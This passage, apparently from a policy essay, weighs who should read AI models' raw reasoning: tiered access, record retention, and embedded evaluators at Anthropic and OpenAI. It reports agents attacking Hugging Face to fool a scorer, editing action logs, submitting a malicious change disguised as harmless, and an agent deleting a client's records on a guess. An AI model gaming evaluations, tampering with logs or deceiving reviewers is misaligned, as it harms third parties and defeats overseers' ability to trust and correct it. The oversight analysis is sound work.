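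Everyone else would get only a short account of the model's reasoning in numbered steps. Developers would run software that cut repetition, put equations and code into plain words and flagged doubtful logic. Users could switch to a more detailed version and report passages they found unclear. Regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission or the EU's AI Office would monitor published measures of transparency and penalise violations.

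The plan's weak point is that rivals would have a strong incentive to pose as universities, or to fund them, to get the raw text. Anthropic has already accused Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts. The fines look too small to deter a serious rival, since one that paid $50,000 for a licence would risk $100,000, which is trivial next to the cost of training a leading model. Defenders can answer that developers could verify a few thousand universities much more easily than millions of ordinary accounts. Researchers could also run their tests on the developer's computers and take away only the results, which would be enough for most work on faithfulness.

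A harder objection to answer is that the tiers depend on what kind of reader someone is, when what matters is often what has happened to them. The furniture maker runs a business, but she never bought a licence. Her software company could have bought one, but probably decided that a tool for tidying databases didn't justify the price. Someone turned down by a bank's model doesn't belong to any of the three groups. The plan also doesn't require anyone to keep the text, so even a licensed business could find that nothing remains. One fix would be to give people more access after an incident. For example, the furniture maker or her software company could get a researcher's view of the one session that went wrong.

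### Keeping the text for investigators

Another approach is to show users very little of the reasoning by default, but keep the raw version and release it to investigators when something goes wrong. In July 2026 METR proposed that outside researchers investigate serious incidents. The researchers would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive anyone, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would also look for training runs that had rewarded the behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

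Storage is cheap even for agents, whose transcripts in the Hugging Face attack often ran to millions of tokens. Tampering is a bigger worry, and agents as well as companies can do it. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents edited some of the action logs they could reach during the attack, although these logs were not the source of the transcripts. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, according to METR's list of its updates. The encrypted copies that deployers already receive, such as the one that the furniture maker's software company holds but can't read, would help because the developer can't quietly change them.

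Retention could also bring back the pressure on training that developers fear from public display. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that expects opposing lawyers to read its models' reasoning has a motive to make that reasoning blander. Legislators could reduce the motive by limiting what courts may do with the text, as American law does with cockpit recordings, and by forbidding developers to train on it. They could not remove it, because the reasoning could still hurt the developer's case even if only a judge saw it.

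### Full text for deployers in high-stakes uses

Asimov Addendum proposes "graduated transparency." Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full reasoning traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test methods of interpreting models, and regulators would get decision records they can audit. A hospital, for example, would agree in writing not to train models on the reasoning, and the developer would then return the raw reasoning to the hospital's account.

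This would let the hospital catch a pattern of errors before it harmed more patients. But it would also create a large collection of the material distillers want. A hospital that used the model on 200,000 cases a year would soon hold far more than the 1,000 examples that were enough to turn an existing model into s1-32B, and hospitals are frequent targets of hackers. Under a cautious version, the hospital would receive encrypted copies of everything, but only disputed cases would be decrypted, plus a random sample that its safety staff could read on the developer's servers. A thief would then get very little, though the hospital would lose some chances to spot errors.

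A rule limited to "critical" uses would also leave people out. Few legislators would class a furniture maker's customer list with a diagnosis, yet losing the list could close her business. A rule based on the harm done rather than the industry would cover her. The two approaches could be combined, with hospitals getting continuous access to the model's reasoning and everyone else getting access after an incident.

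### What outsiders saw at OpenAI

Of these proposals, only confidential access for outside evaluators has a substantial record. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack then tested what outsiders could do with such access after a serious incident.

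Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe their visits to OpenAI's offices in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for the agents' main message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

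OpenAI kept control of a good deal else:

- It defined the dates in scope, and the agreement left out whether its safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies would.
- It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.
- It allowed 30 quotations of raw reasoning in the public version. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased the others.

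METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stated that, apart from the cuts METR had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admitted that its researchers knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their choices in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their findings.

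The reasoning mattered most for explaining why the agents attacked. In it, they wrote mostly about finding out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas someone who saw only the break-in might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so hundreds of agents apparently attacked another company partly to get around a check that didn't exist. One agent wrote that the plan looked malicious and took no part, according to an excerpt in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and a log of actions alone would not have shown why.

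The investigation also produced some of the best evidence on summaries. Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and summarize it. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had the model review the episode again, it suggested that its first summary might have overstated the problem. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers could correct the summary because they had the original transcript, which the furniture maker doesn't have.

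OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* says the report contained "essentially no verbatim model reasoning", so almost everything the public has read in the agents' own words came through METR.

One reader on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after an air crash, required by law if companies wouldn't grant it. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI had no duty to admit anybody and gave the researchers more data each time they asked, but a company with more to hide could have offered the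 same terms and stopped after the first two days.

### The evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies had started by late November, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic moved first, explaining in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it would show evaluators safety information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that they would publish their evidence and conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic has three levels of evaluator. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more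 and can publish without permission. Only METR has reached the top level. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reported that six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' activations, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

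The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, has the task closest to the reasoning question. It will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The table compares Apollo's arrangement with METR's terms at Anthropic, using details from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

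| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Relevant code and data, training results with the available reasoning, and unfinished versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Employees can talk to the team as they would to a colleague in the same field | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
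| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact within narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |

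Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

Many safety researchers think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no set standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the scheme does not meet Altman's commitment.

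Deep access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how far AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The case shows that readers can be left to take conclusions on trust when a company decides how much evidence to release. It doesn't show how the new scheme's narrower redaction categories will work, because the review began before the scheme and allowed Anthropic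 to redact any non-public information.

Critics also doubt that so few people can do the job. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is right if an audit means reading everything, but small teams have found problems. METR reports that one of its staff found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in three weeks, and that a pair from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI in October. A team that picks its own samples can estimate how often summaries are misleading without reading most of them.

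Anthropic's exclusion of customer data is the most relevant term for the furniture maker. Her agent's reasoning repeats names and addresses from her database, so even METR, which has the widest access of any outsider, would normally not see that reasoning. Embedded evaluators can find out whether a developer's summaries and monitors work in general, but she would need another way to read the reasoning in her own case.

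### The deleted records under five arrangements

The table follows her case from the day she discovers the loss, which is day 12.

| Who governs access | What the owner learns | When | Who else can read the raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as now | Which records the agent deleted, and perhaps the misleading summary | Day 12 | The developer's staff, if the company stored it |
| The market | The same, unless her supplier chose an open model and kept its reasoning | Day 12 | The supplier, in that case |
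| A right held by users | An explanation and the raw text, if anyone kept it | About day 42, with a 30-day limit | Nobody new |
| A regulator | Probably nothing about her own case | A year or more later, in a report on many cases | Inspectors |
| A divided scheme | An explanation with the passage about the backup | About day 26 | Her supplier, and an appeal body if the developer refuses |

Under the present arrangement, the software company may have asked for a summary, or it may have kept the default and received nothing readable. If it opted out of storage on the developer's servers, the only remaining text may be an encrypted copy that the company had no particular reason to save. The developer could choose to help, but it would be handing over evidence that its model guessed.

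Competition would help an owner who asked, before buying, whether the supplier keeps a readable record of everything its agents write. Some suppliers could advertise such a record, and an insurer that covers thousands of small firms might insist on one. But the owner in this case was buying a tool to tidy a database, and she most likely compared prices instead.

Existing rights to an explanation would not help her, because they cover decisions about people and the agent made none about her. Her missing customer could ask the firm under the GDPR what data it holds about him, and would learn that it holds none. A new right for users would have to come with a duty to keep the reasoning, or she could win her claim and receive nothing. It would also need a limit, since someone distilling the model could use the same right to request the reasoning from every session.

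A regulator could order the developer to keep the reasoning text and could inspect it, but the loss of one customer list would usually be too small to require an incident report. Officials would notice only if many small firms complained. They could then protect future owners by requiring agents to ask before deleting anything, but the rule would come too late for the owner who lost the list.

Under the divided scheme, a rule requires the software company to keep its encrypted copy for six months. On day 12 the owner complains, and the company sends its copy of that one session to the developer, which has 14 days to decrypt it or refuse in writing. On day 26 the company, having agreed not to train on the raw text, reads it and finds the word "probably". It shows the owner the passage and changes its product so that the agent must check for a backup. If the developer had refused, an independent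 reviewer could have read the text and decided. Each year, an outside evaluator samples the developer's summaries and reports how often they present a guess as a fact.

A distiller could try to exploit this scheme by staging accidents, but this seems a slow way to collect training data, because it would have to produce evidence of harm each time and a customer that reported hundreds of deletions would stand out. Cost is a more serious objection. Somebody has to pay for the appeal body and the evaluators, and a developer with millions of customers could receive a flood of requests, many of them over losses smaller than the cost of answering the request. Software could do most of the decryption, and a small fee, refunded if the text supported the owner's claim, would discourage idle requests.

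Even then, the text alone would not settle the owner's claim. The model may have left something out, and the software company could argue that she should have kept a backup. But she could show an insurer or a small claims court what the agent wrote before it deleted her records. At present she can do that only if the developer agrees.
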